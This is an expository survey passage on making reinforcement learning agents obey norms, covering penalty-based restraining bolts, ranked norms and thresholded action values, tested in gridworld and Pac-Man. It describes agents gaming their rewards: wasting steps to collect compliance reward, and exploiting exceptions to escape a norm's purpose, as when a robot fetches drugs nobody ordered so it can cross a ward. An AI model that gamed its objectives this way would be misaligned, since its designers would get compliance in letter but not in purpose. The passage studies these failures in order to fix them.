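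In the wood example from Neufeld and colleagues, the merchant can fight its way out of the dangerous area, collect ore two steps later, pass a tree two steps after that, and reach the market at step ten. Taking a resource earns 50 and selling it earns 100. With γ = 0.9, obeying the ban on wood is worth 75.4 from the task plus 6.5r from the bolt. Substituting this value into the inequality shows that wasting a step is worthwhile once r exceeds 21.6. But protecting the tree requires a reward above 103.1, because the wood earns 50 immediately and 100 at the market six steps later, and 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶ = 103.1. The other limit, 60.0, applies only to a merchant that stays for all fifteen failed escapes. Shorter delays become attractive at much lower rewards, provided the merchant fights its way out in time.

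The figure of 103.1 holds only if a merchant that takes the wood loses the compliance reward for a single step. But an "always" formula stays false once the agent has broken it, so without a reset the merchant would lose the rewards for all six remaining steps. Obeying would then be better than taking the wood at any r above 22.0, which is still slightly higher than the 21.6 at which delay becomes worthwhile. A merchant that had broken the norm once would also have no reason not to break it again.

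A penalty for violations must also exceed 103.1, but it has no upper limit, because obeying is worth 75.4 whatever the size of the penalty and wasting a step reduces that to 67.8. Neufeld and colleagues later called the tendency to waste steps "procrastination", and they note that a 2024 deep-learning method by Xiao, Li and Wang still has this problem because it rewards compliance.

### The travelling merchant

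Neufeld and colleagues' 2024 system, the normative restraining bolt, penalises norm violations. They tested it in the Travelling Merchant, an environment that Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni created in 2022. The map is a grid with a home square on one side and the market on the other. The merchant earns rewards for extracting wood and ore and for unloading them at the market, and it loses reward if it unloads anywhere else. Under attack, it can fight, unload its goods or try to escape, though escape always fails in these experiments. Labels record the type of square, whether the merchant is under attack, whether the sun has set and what the merchant is carrying.

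Without norms, the merchant learned to take the route with the most resources and to fight in the dangerous areas. The researchers then trained it for 5,000 episodes under each of three sets of norms.

| Set of norms | Penalties | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacifist": stay out of dangerous areas; if attacked in one, unload | 5 for being in a dangerous area, 120 for not unloading under attack | Unloaded in the one dangerous area it had to cross and avoided the other |
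| "Environmentally friendly": take no wood, except when carrying none | 100 for taking wood, with 100 repaid when the exception applies | Took wood once |
| "Early": after leaving home, reach the market before sunset | 50 for missing sunset | Took a shorter and less profitable route |

The pacifist merchant loses 5 for entering a dangerous area and another 120 if it is attacked there and doesn't unload. Because the penalties are separate, a merchant that has already entered still has a reason to unload. Neufeld and colleagues found in 2022 that joining the two norms in one formula would remove that incentive. Suppose the formula is "never be in a dangerous area, and whenever attacked in one, unload". A merchant that stays out satisfies the second half automatically, and one that goes in makes the whole formula false whether or not it unloads.

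The penalty for being in a dangerous area is small, but it does not have to outweigh the resources beyond the second area on its own, because a merchant that enters must also hand over its goods or incur the penalty of 120. According to Neufeld and colleagues, the merchant would still have entered the second area if the system had not reset the automaton after the first violation.

The deadline needs no extra mechanism, but the merchant incurs the penalty only at sunset. When it chooses its route in the morning, it discounts the penalty of 50, so a longer day would require a larger one.

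When a permission applies, the reward added back must equal the penalty. If a hospital robot lost 5 for each ward cell and got back 6 when it carried emergency drugs, it would gain 1 per cell. That gain would cancel the penalty for taking a step, so the robot could linger in the ward without losing any reward. Overlapping exceptions cause the same problem. If a second exception allowed the robot into the ward during a fire alarm, a robot carrying emergency drugs during an alarm would lose 5 and get back 10. The designer therefore has to write the exceptions so that only one can apply at a time.

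The researchers set all these penalties by trial and error. The case studies therefore show that suitable penalties exist for each set of norms, but not that a designer could choose them in advance. The researchers also had to configure the pacifist experiment so that the merchant kept moving toward the market. In the 2025 version, Neufeld and colleagues report that a merchant with only the ban on dangerous areas circles near its home until time runs out, because every route to the market crosses a dangerous area. Penalties remove the reward for delay, but an agent will still stand still if that is the way to obey that loses the least reward. Whether that is a failure depends on the norm. A hospital might want its robot to wait all night outside a quarantined ward, but probably not outside one that is closed for cleaning.

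### Norm avoidance

Exceptions also give an agent loopholes that no penalty can close. Suppose the hospital subtracts 5 from its robot's reward for each ward cell it enters and adds the 5 back if the robot is carrying emergency drugs. Without drugs, the route through the ward is worth 16 − 10 = 6 and the route around it is worth 12, so the robot should go around. But a cabinet near its starting point holds emergency drugs, and fetching a box adds only one step. With the box, both penalties are cancelled and the ward route is worth 16 − 1 = 15. The robot will learn to carry drugs that nobody ordered on every trip. Raising the penalty to 500 doesn't help, because the amount added back rises with it.

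Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, call this norm avoidance, meaning that the agent obeys the letter of a norm but uses a loophole to get around its purpose. Deontic logicians had discussed the problem since the 1990s, and people do it too. In his 2026 thesis, Alcaraz says dog adoptions rose during the COVID-19 lockdowns partly because people wanted an excuse to go outside. He also describes a Pac-Man agent that may not eat ghosts, except for an orange ghost beside it, in self-defence. Eating ghosts earns points, so the agent has a reason to go and stand next to orange ones. The merchant's permission to take wood has a similar gap, because a merchant that dropped its wood would be free to cut more. The game happens to discourage this by penalising the merchant for unloading goods away from the market.

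Alcaraz distinguishes norm avoidance from reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a faulty reward function while doing badly at what the designer wanted. An agent that avoids a norm completes its task, but in the wrong way. For an agent trained on R′, though, there is little difference between the two, because R′ is the designer's attempt to specify "deliver the parcel and respect the ward", and the robot with the stolen drugs scores well on it without respecting the ward.

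His definition applies to a single step that goes against a norm which an exception has defeated. Such a step is avoidance unless the agent has one of two excuses:

- Something outside the agent defeated the norm, and no path to the agent's goal complies with it.
- The norm was defeated on a fully compliant path to one of the agent's goals, and no other compliant path would have left it in force.

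The thesis defines a step as avoidance if either condition fails. Read literally, that would include driving on the pavement because an obstacle blocks the only road, which Alcaraz treats as correct behaviour. His test cases fit the reading given here, in which a step is avoidance only if both conditions fail.

To apply the definition, an agent must work out whether it caused the exception. Alcaraz trains an additional Q-value for each norm. This value is 0 if the agent expects the norm to stay in force and −1 if it expects an exception to defeat it. The agent is responsible for the defeat if it takes an action when another action has a higher value. A robot that opens the drug cabinet is responsible, because it could have left the cabinet shut. If a nurse puts the drugs in its tray, nothing the robot can do will change the value, so it isn't responsible. The agent keeps a record of its responsibility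 until the end of the episode.

The remedies give up the single sum R′ in favour of a lexicographic ordering, which compares actions on one objective at a time and moves to the next only to break ties. Alcaraz proposes three versions:

| Version | Order in which the agent compares actions |
|---|---|
| Lex | Fewest violations; least non-compliance with norms that the agent itself defeated; most reward |
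| Lex-C | Fewest violations; least non-compliance with norms that the agent itself defeated; most goals reached; least non-compliance of any kind; most reward |
| Lex-O | As Lex-C, but it forgives the agent for defeating a norm on an otherwise compliant path to a goal |

Any of the three would stop the robot from raiding the cabinet. Going through the ward with stolen drugs is not a violation, but it is non-compliance with a norm that the robot defeated. Going around is neither. Reward has the lowest priority, so the three extra points for the ward don't affect the choice. Lex needs the least information from the designer, who for the other two must also list the agent's goals and the states in which it achieves them.

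To test the remedies, Alcaraz classified situations by three yes-or-no questions: whether the agent defeated the norm, whether there is a fully compliant path to the goal, and whether there is a second goal that the agent can reach only by defeating the norm. He dropped two of the eight combinations as impossible, because an agent pursuing a second goal cannot defeat a norm that something else has already defeated. He built a small deterministic environment for each of the other six.

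| Situation | Agent defeats the norm | Compliant path | Second goal | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks a car's only road, and cars may use the pavement only when the road is blocked | No | No | No | Drive on the pavement |
| The same, but there is a longer way round | No | Yes | No | Take the longer way |
| A household may buy from the national grid only if it has drawn less than the optimal amount from a shared pool, so it underuses the pool in order to buy and store energy | Yes | No | No | Draw the optimal amount and buy nothing |
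| The same, but the household draws less in order to share with its neighbours | Yes | No | Yes | Share, then buy |
| A tram may speed only when it is late, so it waits for extra passengers and then speeds | Yes | Yes | No | Leave on time |
| The same, but serving a crowded stop is a goal in itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Wait, keep to the speed limit and shorten the next stop |

An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in just the first situation. Lex behaved correctly in four, but failed with the car that had a longer way round and with the household that shared. Lex-C failed only with the household that shared, because it stopped the household from buying energy after sharing. Lex-O behaved correctly in all six. Where a method rated two paths as equally good, Alcaraz scored it on the worse one.

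These results show that the orderings do what their designer intended in worlds with a handful of states. The comparison lacks an agent with a large penalty for violations, which is the kind of agent that norm avoidance should affect most. The reward maximiser is a weak substitute because it broke the norm in some of the situations. A penalised agent would presumably not break the norm but would still make the tram late on purpose. Lex-O's perfect score also depends on judging that the sharing household may buy energy afterwards. Alcaraz says that anyone who disagrees can use Lex-C, which would then be correct throughout.

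### When using an exception is legitimate

Someone who adopted a dog before the lockdown, or who wanted one anyway, does nothing wrong by walking it. Alcaraz would not outlaw insincere adoptions either, because people have a right to own dogs and such a law would also catch sincere owners. He argues that artificial agents have no such rights, so they should behave ideally as well as permissibly.

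His method has no access to intentions, so it relies on the list of goals instead. Both trams wait at a stop and pick up more passengers. The method treats the first as avoiding the speed limit, because extra passengers only add to its reward, and the second as having a good reason to be late, because the designer listed serving them as a goal. An operator who wanted its trams to speed could therefore bring them a step closer to permission by adding a goal to the list.

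Other agents can also trigger the exception. Alcaraz notes that his approach does not cover agents that cooperate to defeat each other's norms. If one delivery robot loaded emergency drugs onto another, the second robot would not be responsible for the exception, and under Lex it would drive straight through the ward.

The requirement that no compliant path exists can also make the robot follow the norm when it should use the exception. Suppose a pharmacist gives the robot emergency drugs for a patient on the far side of the ward. The way around is compliant and reaches the patient, so Lex-C and Lex-O would both send the robot that way, even though it is four steps slower and the exception is meant to save those steps. Alcaraz's three questions have the same answers for the robot as for the car with a longer way round, yet only the car should take the longer route. The hospital could fix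 this by making the goal "deliver within five steps", which the way around would miss. It could also restrict the exception to drugs that a doctor has ordered, and then a plain penalty would be enough to stop the robot from raiding the cabinet.

Both repairs require the designer to think about what the exception is for. In *Built to Behave*, Tulcan (2026) tries to have the agent do this reasoning. The paper's value-based restraining bolt treats norms as products of human values and permits a violation whenever the values behind the norm justify it, even if nobody wrote an exception for the case.

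## Setting penalty sizes and ranking conflicting norms

Trial and error can find a penalty for one norm, but this is harder with several norms, because raising the penalty for one can lead the agent to break another. Suppose repairs have closed part of the corridor around the ward, so every route from the delivery robot's dock to the laboratory crosses at least one ward cell. The robot has to deliver a blood sample before noon and cannot do so without entering the ward. The hospital has decided that meeting the deadline matters more than staying out of the ward. As before, the robot earns 20 for a delivery and loses 1 for each step, with no discounting. It loses nothing by waiting at the dock.

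| Option | Steps | Deadlines missed | Ward cells entered | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 4 | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| Middle route | 12 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Long route | 16 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Wait at the dock | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The hospital wants the long route, which meets the deadline with the fewest ward cells. With penalties of 10 for a missed deadline and 2 for each ward cell, the robot takes the short route, for a total of 16 − 6 = 10. If the hospital then raises the ward penalty to 50, the long route comes to 4 − 50 = −46 and waiting comes to −10. The robot therefore stays at its dock and misses the deadline, so raising the penalty for the less important norm makes it break the more important one.

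Neufeld and colleagues introduced the ordered normative restraining bolt in 2025. It detects and penalises violations as the normative restraining bolt does, but the designer ranks the norms and an algorithm calculates how large each penalty has to be.

### One objective for each norm

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a list of rewards at each step instead of a single number. The ordered bolt gives each norm its own entry in this list, which is −1 when the norm's automaton registers a violation and 0 otherwise. The last entry is the task reward. The agent learns a separate Q-value for every entry. To choose an action, it multiplies each norm's Q-value by that norm's weight, adds the results to the task's Q-value and takes the action with the highest total.

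The weights act as penalties, since a weight of 6 on an entry of −1 subtracts 6. For fixed weights, the best behaviour is the same as with the single reward R′. But keeping the entries separate lets the designer start with the behaviour the norms require and find weights that produce it.

The method for doing this comes from research on moral values. *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) developed it for a single value, and *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) extended it to several ranked values. In the 2023 version, the designer writes a reward function for each value by hand, giving praiseworthy actions positive numbers and blameworthy ones negative numbers. Neufeld and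 colleagues replaced these functions with the violation counts from their automata.

### Finding the smallest sufficient penalties

The calculation starts by finding every policy that would be best under some set of positive weights. The middle route is never best, because it beats the long route only when the penalty w for a ward cell is below 4, and it beats the short route only when w is above 8. Each of the other three options is best under some weights, and together they make up the convex hull. If one plots every policy as a point, with its task reward and violation counts as coordinates, the hull policies are corners on the outer boundary of the points.

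The middle route is a reasonable compromise because it crosses fewer ward cells than the short route and earns more reward than the long one. But no fixed penalties would produce it for a hospital that preferred it. As *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) points out, a sweep over all possible weights can only recover policies on the hull.

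*Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) showed how to find the hull without checking policies one by one. Its algorithm, convex hull value iteration, extends standard value iteration, which repeatedly recalculates each action's value from the immediate reward and the best value available in the next state. The extended version keeps a set of value lists for each action instead of one number. At each update, it pools the lists available in the next state and discards those that no weights would make best. It multiplies the rest by the discount factor and adds the immediate rewards. If an action can lead to several next states, it combines their sets in proportion to each state's probability. Once the sets stop changing, they contain the best values for every choice of weights.

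Barrett and Narayanan tried this on a game with two resources and two enemy squares, which later researchers expanded into the Travelling Merchant. They found six policies, each optimal under some mix of priorities. The algorithm needs the probability of every transition, so the designer must have a model of the environment, even though the agent that later trains with the weights does not need one.

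The next step is to sort the hull policies by the ranking. Both remaining routes meet the deadline, and the long one enters fewer ward cells, so it becomes the target. A linear program, which minimises a sum subject to a list of inequalities, then looks for the lowest total penalties that make the target better than everything else on the hull. If d is the penalty for a missed deadline, there are two inequalities:

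- The long route beats the short one if 4 − w > 16 − 3w, which means w > 6.
- The long route beats waiting if 4 − w > −d, which means d > w − 4.

The answer is just over 6 for each ward cell and just over 2 for a missed deadline.

### What the theorems guarantee

Sometimes no single policy minimises the discounted count of violations for every norm. Neufeld and colleagues prove that such a policy exists if every state offers at least one action that is optimal for all the norms. This condition fails when the robot is at its dock, because leaving is best for the deadline norm and waiting is best for the ward norm.

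The condition is unnecessary when the ranking of the norms is complete. There is always a policy that does as well as possible on the top norm, then as well as possible on the second without doing worse on the first, and so on. Neufeld and colleagues prove that every policy that is optimal under the computed weights has this property.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had shown that such weights always exist in a finite problem. With one norm, they take the best policy among those with the fewest violations and compare it with each policy that has more, dividing the other policy's extra task reward by its extra violations. Any penalty above the largest of these ratios is enough. The short route earns 12 more than the long one but passes through two more ward cells, which gives the 6 found above. With more norms, the proof combines the lower-ranked objectives into one weighted sum and repeats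 the argument for the next norm up.

All of this assumes an optimal policy, as Neufeld and colleagues note in AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025). Using the smallest possible weights makes such a policy harder to learn. With penalties of 6.01 for a ward cell and 2.02 for a missed deadline, the long route totals −2.01, waiting −2.02 and the short route −2.03. A tiny error in the learned Q-values could leave the robot at its dock or send it through all three ward cells. Penalties of 10 for both would put the long route 4 ahead of the next best option.

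Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest weights because they assume that incentives cost the designer something. That makes sense for payments to people, but in a simulation a larger penalty costs no more than a smaller one. The linear program includes a small constant that sets the target's margin over the alternatives, and a designer could increase that constant.

### Why a weight is not a priority

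Neufeld and colleagues tested the method on a merchant with two conflicting norms. The higher-ranked norm required the merchant to reach the market before sunset. The lower-ranked norm banned it from dangerous areas, but every route to the market crosses at least one. The algorithm returned a weight of 15.5 for the sunset norm and 57.5 for the ban. After training for 10,000 episodes, the merchant crossed the first dangerous area and reached the market on time. It avoided the second, even though the path through it offered more resources.

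The lower-ranked norm has the larger weight because a weight measures how much pressure a norm needs in addition to the task reward. The merchant sells its goods at the market, so the task already encourages it to obey the sunset norm. The ban on dangerous areas works against the task and has to outweigh the extra resources. The hospital's penalties of 2 and 6 follow the same pattern.

Moving a norm up the ranking can even lower the minimum penalty for breaking it. If the hospital decides that staying out of the ward matters more than the deadline, the robot should wait at its dock. With a deadline penalty close to zero, the ward penalty has to exceed only 5⅓, down from 6 when the ward norm ranked second.

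A weight also depends on which other norms are in force. When Neufeld and colleagues combined the ban on dangerous areas with the duty to unload under attack, the ban needed a weight of only 2.9 and the duty 67.7. The ban's weight was about one-twentieth of its weight in the other experiment, because the duty to unload already makes dangerous routes less attractive. Both computed weights are well below the 5 and 120 that the researchers had earlier set by hand.

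Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that ranks pedestrian safety above passenger comfort, and comfort above reaching its destination. The computed weights are 0.55 for safety, 0.75 for comfort and 1 for the destination. Since the reward functions subtract 10 for each incident, the car loses 5.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 7.5 for driving over a bumpy patch. In this environment the car still learns to avoid both, because one policy reaches the destination without either and the weights only have to make that policy score highest. For another road, designers should keep the ranking but recompute the weights. Copying them would be dangerous, because hitting a pedestrian there might improve the car's other rewards by more than 5.5.

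### The cost of the calculation, and changing the norms afterwards

Finding the weights for the merchant's two conflicting norms took about 2.5 hours on one processor core and up to 256 gigabytes of memory, on a map small enough for a table of Q-values. Computing the hull takes this much time and memory because, in the worst case, every policy is optimal for some weights, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Each automaton also multiplies the number of states.

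Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured how computing time grows with the number of objectives, using an artificial grid with one dimension for each objective. With seven positions per dimension, computing the hull took about 6 seconds for four objectives, 49 seconds for five, 12 minutes for six and 4.8 hours for seven. Some of that increase occurs because the grid also grows, from about 2,400 states to about 820,000. Sorting the policies and solving the linear program together took less than 0.02 seconds.

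The designer runs the computationally heavy step once, before training. If the ranking changes later, only the two lighter steps have to run again. To suspend a norm, Neufeld and colleagues set its weight to 0 and leave the learned Q-values unchanged. They may have to solve the linear program again for the remaining norms, but they don't have to recompute the hull. In their test, the merchant was forbidden to take wood, but after 15 time steps it was permitted to do so if it was carrying none. It passed the first tree, cut wood from the second once the permission applied, and then obeyed the ban again.

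This test is easy because cutting wood is a single action. The learned Q-values estimate what the agent will receive if it keeps following the policy it learned with the old norms. Suppose the original 8-step way around the ward is open again, the robot can turn back partway, and it has learned to avoid the ward. Its Q-value for a step towards the ward is 10, because its learned policy would then turn it round, and its Q-value for setting off around the ward is 12. If the hospital lifts the ban by setting its weight to 0, the robot still goes around, although the ward route is now worth 16. To switch to the ward route, it would need more training or the full set of values from convex hull value iteration.

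### When strict ranking keeps the car in the garage

A lexicographic ordering uses lower-ranked objectives only to break ties. In the merchant's small world, several routes reach the market before sunset, so the lower-ranked norm can decide between them. Exact ties are much rarer where outcomes depend on chance.

Neufeld and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions. Since only staying in the garage eliminates the risk of a collision, a strict ranking keeps the car there forever, however small the risk of a trip and whatever the passenger wants.

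If a trip earns the car a reward of 10 and the risk of a collision is one in 100,000, the penalty for a collision has to exceed 1,000,000 to keep the car at home, as the ranking requires. Convex hull value iteration and the linear program would therefore return a number just above 1,000,000. The fault lies in the ranking, because few people who put safety first think that avoiding a one-in-100,000 risk is worth any sacrifice.

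One remedy is to ignore violations below a tolerated level. In the 2026 paper, the designer instead writes a formula that scores a policy's overall behaviour, and the method then searches for penalties that lead to a high score.

### Searching for penalties by sampling

The search also avoids computing the hull, which would be infeasible in an environment as large as Pac-Man. Each trial proceeds as follows:

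1. The search program picks a penalty between 50 and 5,000 for each norm.
2. A deep reinforcement learning algorithm trains five policies with those penalties.
3. Each policy plays 1,000 games, and the program records the average score and the average number of violations.
4. The program combines these averages into one number, ζ, and uses the results so far to choose the next penalties.

After 100 trials, the researchers keep the penalties with the highest ζ. The formula is

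ζ = S / S_max + Σ b^w(i) · Cᵢ

Here S is the average game score and S_max is the highest possible score. Cᵢ measures compliance with norm i, from 0 if the agent breaks the norm as often as the game allows to 1 if it never breaks it. The rank w(i) is a whole number, higher for more important norms, and two norms can share a rank. The parameter b sets how much more each rank counts than the one below. With b = 10, the coefficient is 1 for the task, 10 for norms of rank 1, and 100 for norms of rank 2.

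If b is large enough, the policy with the highest ζ is the one a lexicographic ordering would select. With a smaller b, a big improvement on a lower norm can make up for a slight loss on a higher one. Suppose completing the trip raises the car's S / S_max from 0 to 1, and avoiding collisions is its only norm. With b = 10, a one-in-100,000 risk of collision lowers ζ by 0.0001, so the car should drive. It should stay in the garage only if b exceeds 100,000.

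Because the formula uses averages, it can hide differences that matter. Over a hundred games, an average of 0.04 violations per game could mean one violation in each of four games or four violations in a single game, and both agents would get the same ζ. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* argues more generally that no linear statistic can distinguish an objective for each episode from an objective for the average.

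When Neufeld and colleagues used the search on the Travelling Merchant, it found different penalties from the exact method but led to the same policy. This is a useful check, but only on a problem small enough for the exact method to solve.

### Six sets of norms in Pac-Man

The main experiments used a Pac-Man maze of 5 by 18 cells, with 55 food pellets, two ghosts that wander at random and two power pellets that make the ghosts edible for a while. Pac-Man earns 10 points for each food pellet, 200 for each ghost and 500 for clearing the maze. He loses 1 point per step, and 500 if a ghost catches him. The researchers combined four norms into six sets:

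- "Vegan" forbids eating ghosts.
- "Vegetarian" also forbids it, but permits eating the blue ghost.
- "Hungry" requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before his score reaches 100.
- "Hungry Vegan" combines the ban with the duty to eat one in time, so the two norms conflict. The duty ranks higher.
- "Hungry Vegetarian" adds the permission to that conflict, and Pac-Man can now satisfy everything by eating the blue ghost.
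- "Hungry Penalty Vegan" adds a contrary-to-duty obligation to Hungry Vegan. After eating a ghost, Pac-Man must stand still for one turn.

The agents learned using two standard algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) uses a neural network to estimate Q-values. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly and limits how far each update can change it. Both received 83 facts about the game, such as the positions of the ghosts, along with the current state of every automaton. The results are averages over 20 trained policies that each played 10,000 games.

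| Norms | Deadlines missed per game, DQN / PPO | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game, DQN / PPO | Games won, DQN / PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (violations counted, not penalised) | 0.647 / 0.727 | 3.712 / 3.644 | 84% / 85% |
| Vegan | – | 0.009 / 0.005 | 93% / 89% |
| Vegetarian | – | 0.053 / 0.024 | 90% / 88% |
| Hungry | 0.121 / 0.056 | – | 82% / 83% |
| Hungry Vegan | 0.406 / 0.036 | 0.093 / 1.032 | 18% / 82% |
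| Hungry Vegetarian | 0.173 / 0.048 | 0.206 / 0.400 | 89% / 86% |
| Hungry Penalty Vegan | 0.119 / 0.033 | 0.860 / 1.099 | 77% / 90% |

Both algorithms learned the simple prohibition almost perfectly, and their agents ate fewer than one ghost per hundred games. The DQN agents' average score fell from 1,490 to 869, a smaller drop than the roughly 740 points they had earned from the ghosts they no longer ate. The DQN agents also won more often than agents without norms.

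The search produced a penalty of 1,637 for eating a ghost. The formula for ζ is a weighted sum of score and violations, so a designer could in principle take a penalty directly from its coefficients, which make eating one ghost as bad as losing about 4,490 points. A perfect learner that did not discount future rewards could train with that number, without the search. For real learners, the search is worthwhile because it finds penalties that work within a limited amount of training.

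When agents were permitted to eat the blue ghost, PPO agents committed fewer violations than DQN agents, partly because they were too cautious. They ate only 0.73 permitted ghosts per game, compared with 1.90 for DQN agents and about 1.8 for agents without norms. Neufeld and colleagues think PPO had trouble using the facts it received to tell the ghosts apart.

The algorithms differed most on Hungry Vegan. An ideal agent would eat exactly one ghost, in time to meet the deadline. The PPO agents came close, eating 1.03 ghosts per game and missing few deadlines. The DQN agents won only 18% of games. They missed the deadline in 41% of games and ate a ghost in at most 9%. In the remaining half, Pac-Man neither ate a ghost nor reached 100 points, so the game ended before the deadline arrived and the automaton recorded no violation. The average score was 44.

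The researchers searched for the Hungry Vegan penalties with PPO, because it did better in preliminary runs, and then reused them for DQN. In Hungry Penalty Vegan, which contains the same conflict but came with its own penalties, DQN won 77% of games, so the collapse does not show that DQN cannot handle conflicting norms. The contrary-to-duty obligation also caused little difficulty there. DQN agents always stood still after eating a ghost, and PPO agents failed to do so only 0.003 times per game.

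Hungry Vegetarian shows the effect of b. The deadline has rank 2 and the ban rank 1, and a game allows at most one missed deadline and two eaten orange ghosts. With b = 10, one missed deadline counts as much as twenty eaten orange ghosts. When Neufeld and colleagues recalculated which penalties would be chosen at higher values of b, compliance with the deadline improved only slightly, while violations of the ban rose considerably. This is a milder form of the garage problem, in which a small gain on the top norm outweighs a large gain on a lower one. The search also missed better penalties. An alternative set reduced DQN's missed deadlines from 0.173 to 0.078 per game and the forbidden ghosts it ate from 0.206 to 0.052, but lowered its average score by 41 points.

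### Learning from images

In other experiments, DQN agents received greyscale pictures of the game instead of the 83 facts. They violated the simple prohibition even less often than before, at 0.0009 times per game. With the permission, violations rose to 0.101 per game, because scared ghosts turn very pale shades of blue and orange that are hard to distinguish. Under Hungry alone, the agents missed 0.139 deadlines per game and won 65% of games.

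Training failed to produce good policies for any of the three norm sets that combine the duty to eat a ghost with the ban on eating ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delay before the penalty for not eating a ghost. The agent receives a penalty as soon as it eats a ghost, but the penalty for not eating one comes only when the score reaches 100. The agent has to connect that later penalty to choices many steps earlier, while it learns from the immediate penalty to avoid ghosts.

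The pictures made the game harder to read, but the norms were no harder to read because the automata still received correct labels from the game and passed their states to the network. An agent that had to recognise a blue ghost before its detector could apply the permission would also face the labelling errors discussed earlier.

### Penalties compared with planning

Two other methods have enforced comparable norms on deep reinforcement learning agents in Pac-Man, and both use planning. *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning* (Adam and Eiter, 2025) leaves the trained agent unchanged and corrects its choices while it acts. Its "policy fix" uses a model of the environment to look a fixed number of steps ahead. It selects the plan with the smallest worst-case penalty and breaks ties by staying as close as possible to the agent's own ranking of actions.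 In one example, an agent crosses a board without killing frogs that move unpredictably, so a fully compliant plan has to be safe however the frogs move. *OFTEN-DEEPRL* (Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues, 2025) builds such fixes into the deep learning agent's policy.

| Method | Vegan: violations / score | Vegetarian: violations / score |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties with PPO | 0.005 / 839 | 0.024 / 963 |
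| Penalties with DQN | 0.009 / 869 | 0.053 / 1,214 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 / 825 | 0.03 / 1,139 |
| Policy fixes | 0.19 / 793 | 0.05 / 900 |

The penalties clearly did better on the simple prohibition. With the permission, the result is closer, because OFTEN-DEEPRL violated the norms less often than DQN and scored higher than PPO. Neufeld and colleagues took the planners' figures from Lopez-Miguel and colleagues and trained their own agents on more games, although each training step is slower with a planner. The comparison also leaves out the harder sets of norms. Both planning methods handle only maintenance obligations, so they cannot express a deadline like the one in Hungry.

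Planning has an advantage when a norm appears after training. Adam and Eiter designed their fixes to keep an agent in service until a retrained policy is ready. The fixes need a model of the environment, which the penalty method does not, but they can apply a new norm without retraining. Training one of the longer Pac-Man policies with penalties takes about five hours on a single processor core. A full search that trains five such policies in each of 100 trials would take about 2,500 hours of processor time for one set of norms.

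## Norm terms in the action values

A designer can avoid searching for a penalty by keeping violations out of the reward. The agent tracks violations separately and applies the norms only when it chooses an action. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) describes the general form, in which the norms define a region of acceptable states and actions, and the agent takes the most valuable action inside it. If the region contains no action for the current state, the norms are in an unresolved conflict. The designer therefore has to decide how the agent works out which actions are acceptable and what it should do when none are.

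### A second Q-value for violations

In 2022 Neufeld proposed norm-guided reinforcement learning, which gives the agent two Q-values for every action. Q_R estimates the future task reward. Q_V estimates future violations as a negative number, which the agent learns from a violation signal v. The signal is −1 when the theorem prover finds that an action violates the norms and 0 otherwise. The agent updates Q_R with the usual Q-learning rule, and Q_V with the same rule, using v in place of r:

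Q_V(s, a) ← Q_V(s, a) + α [ v + γ max Q_V(s′, a′) − Q_V(s, a) ]

For the delivery robot, with no discounting and two ward cells on the short route, going through the ward has a Q_R of 16 and a Q_V of −2, while going around has a Q_R of 12 and a Q_V of 0.

One way to choose between them is a weighted sum, Q_R + w × Q_V. The weight w acts as a penalty, so the robot goes around once w exceeds 2. The alternative is thresholded lexicographic selection, which Neufeld took from earlier work on agents with several objectives. It uses a threshold C:

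1. Replace each action's Q_V with C if it is higher than C.
2. Keep the actions with the highest resulting value.
3. Among those, take the action with the highest Q_R.

Neufeld sets C to 0. Q_V is never above 0, so the first step changes nothing, and the rule is a plain lexicographic ordering with violations first. With a lower threshold, all actions whose Q_V is at or above it count as equally good on violations. The table compares the rules on the original map and after repairs that lengthen the way around to 14 steps, which lowers its Q_R to 6.

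| Rule | Way around takes 8 steps | Way around takes 14 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 3 | Around (12 against 10) | Ward (10 against 6) |
| Threshold of 0 | Around | Around |
| Threshold of −1 | Around | Around |
| Threshold of −2 | Ward | Ward |

A weight that works on one map can fail on another, but a threshold of 0 works on both. With this threshold, the robot would still go around even if that took 100 steps and lost far more reward than the delivery gives.

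Thresholds can also select compromises that no fixed penalty can produce. When every route to the laboratory crossed the ward, no penalties made the robot take the middle route, which has two ward cells and a task reward of 8. Suppose the robot commits to a route at its dock and compares missed deadlines first, with a threshold of 0, and ward cells second, with a threshold of −2. Waiting is eliminated because it would miss the deadline, and the short route is eliminated because it has three ward cells. The middle and long routes both count as −2, so the robot takes the middle route for its higher task reward.

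Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies are most compliant. Doubling the violation signal doubles every Q_V and leaves their order unchanged, so the signal can be −1. This is enough for a threshold of 0, but a weighted sum still needs a w that suits the size of the signal. If the signal were −0.5 and w stayed at 3, the ward would be worth 16 − 3 = 13, and the robot would go through it. Neufeld uses the convex hull method described earlier to find a suitable w.

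Another difficulty is that each update takes the maximum for its own objective, as if the agent would go on to pursue that objective alone. Suppose two corridors lead from the dock, both outside the ward. The first leads to a junction where the robot can either cut through the ward, for a total return of 16, or take a long detour, for a total of 6. The second leads to the laboratory without crossing the ward, for a total of 12. Both corridors have a Q_V of 0, because the robot can still avoid the ward from either. But the first has a Q_R of 16, which the robot can get only by cutting through the ward. The robot therefore takes the first corridor, refuses to enter the ward at the junction and ends up with 6 instead of 12.

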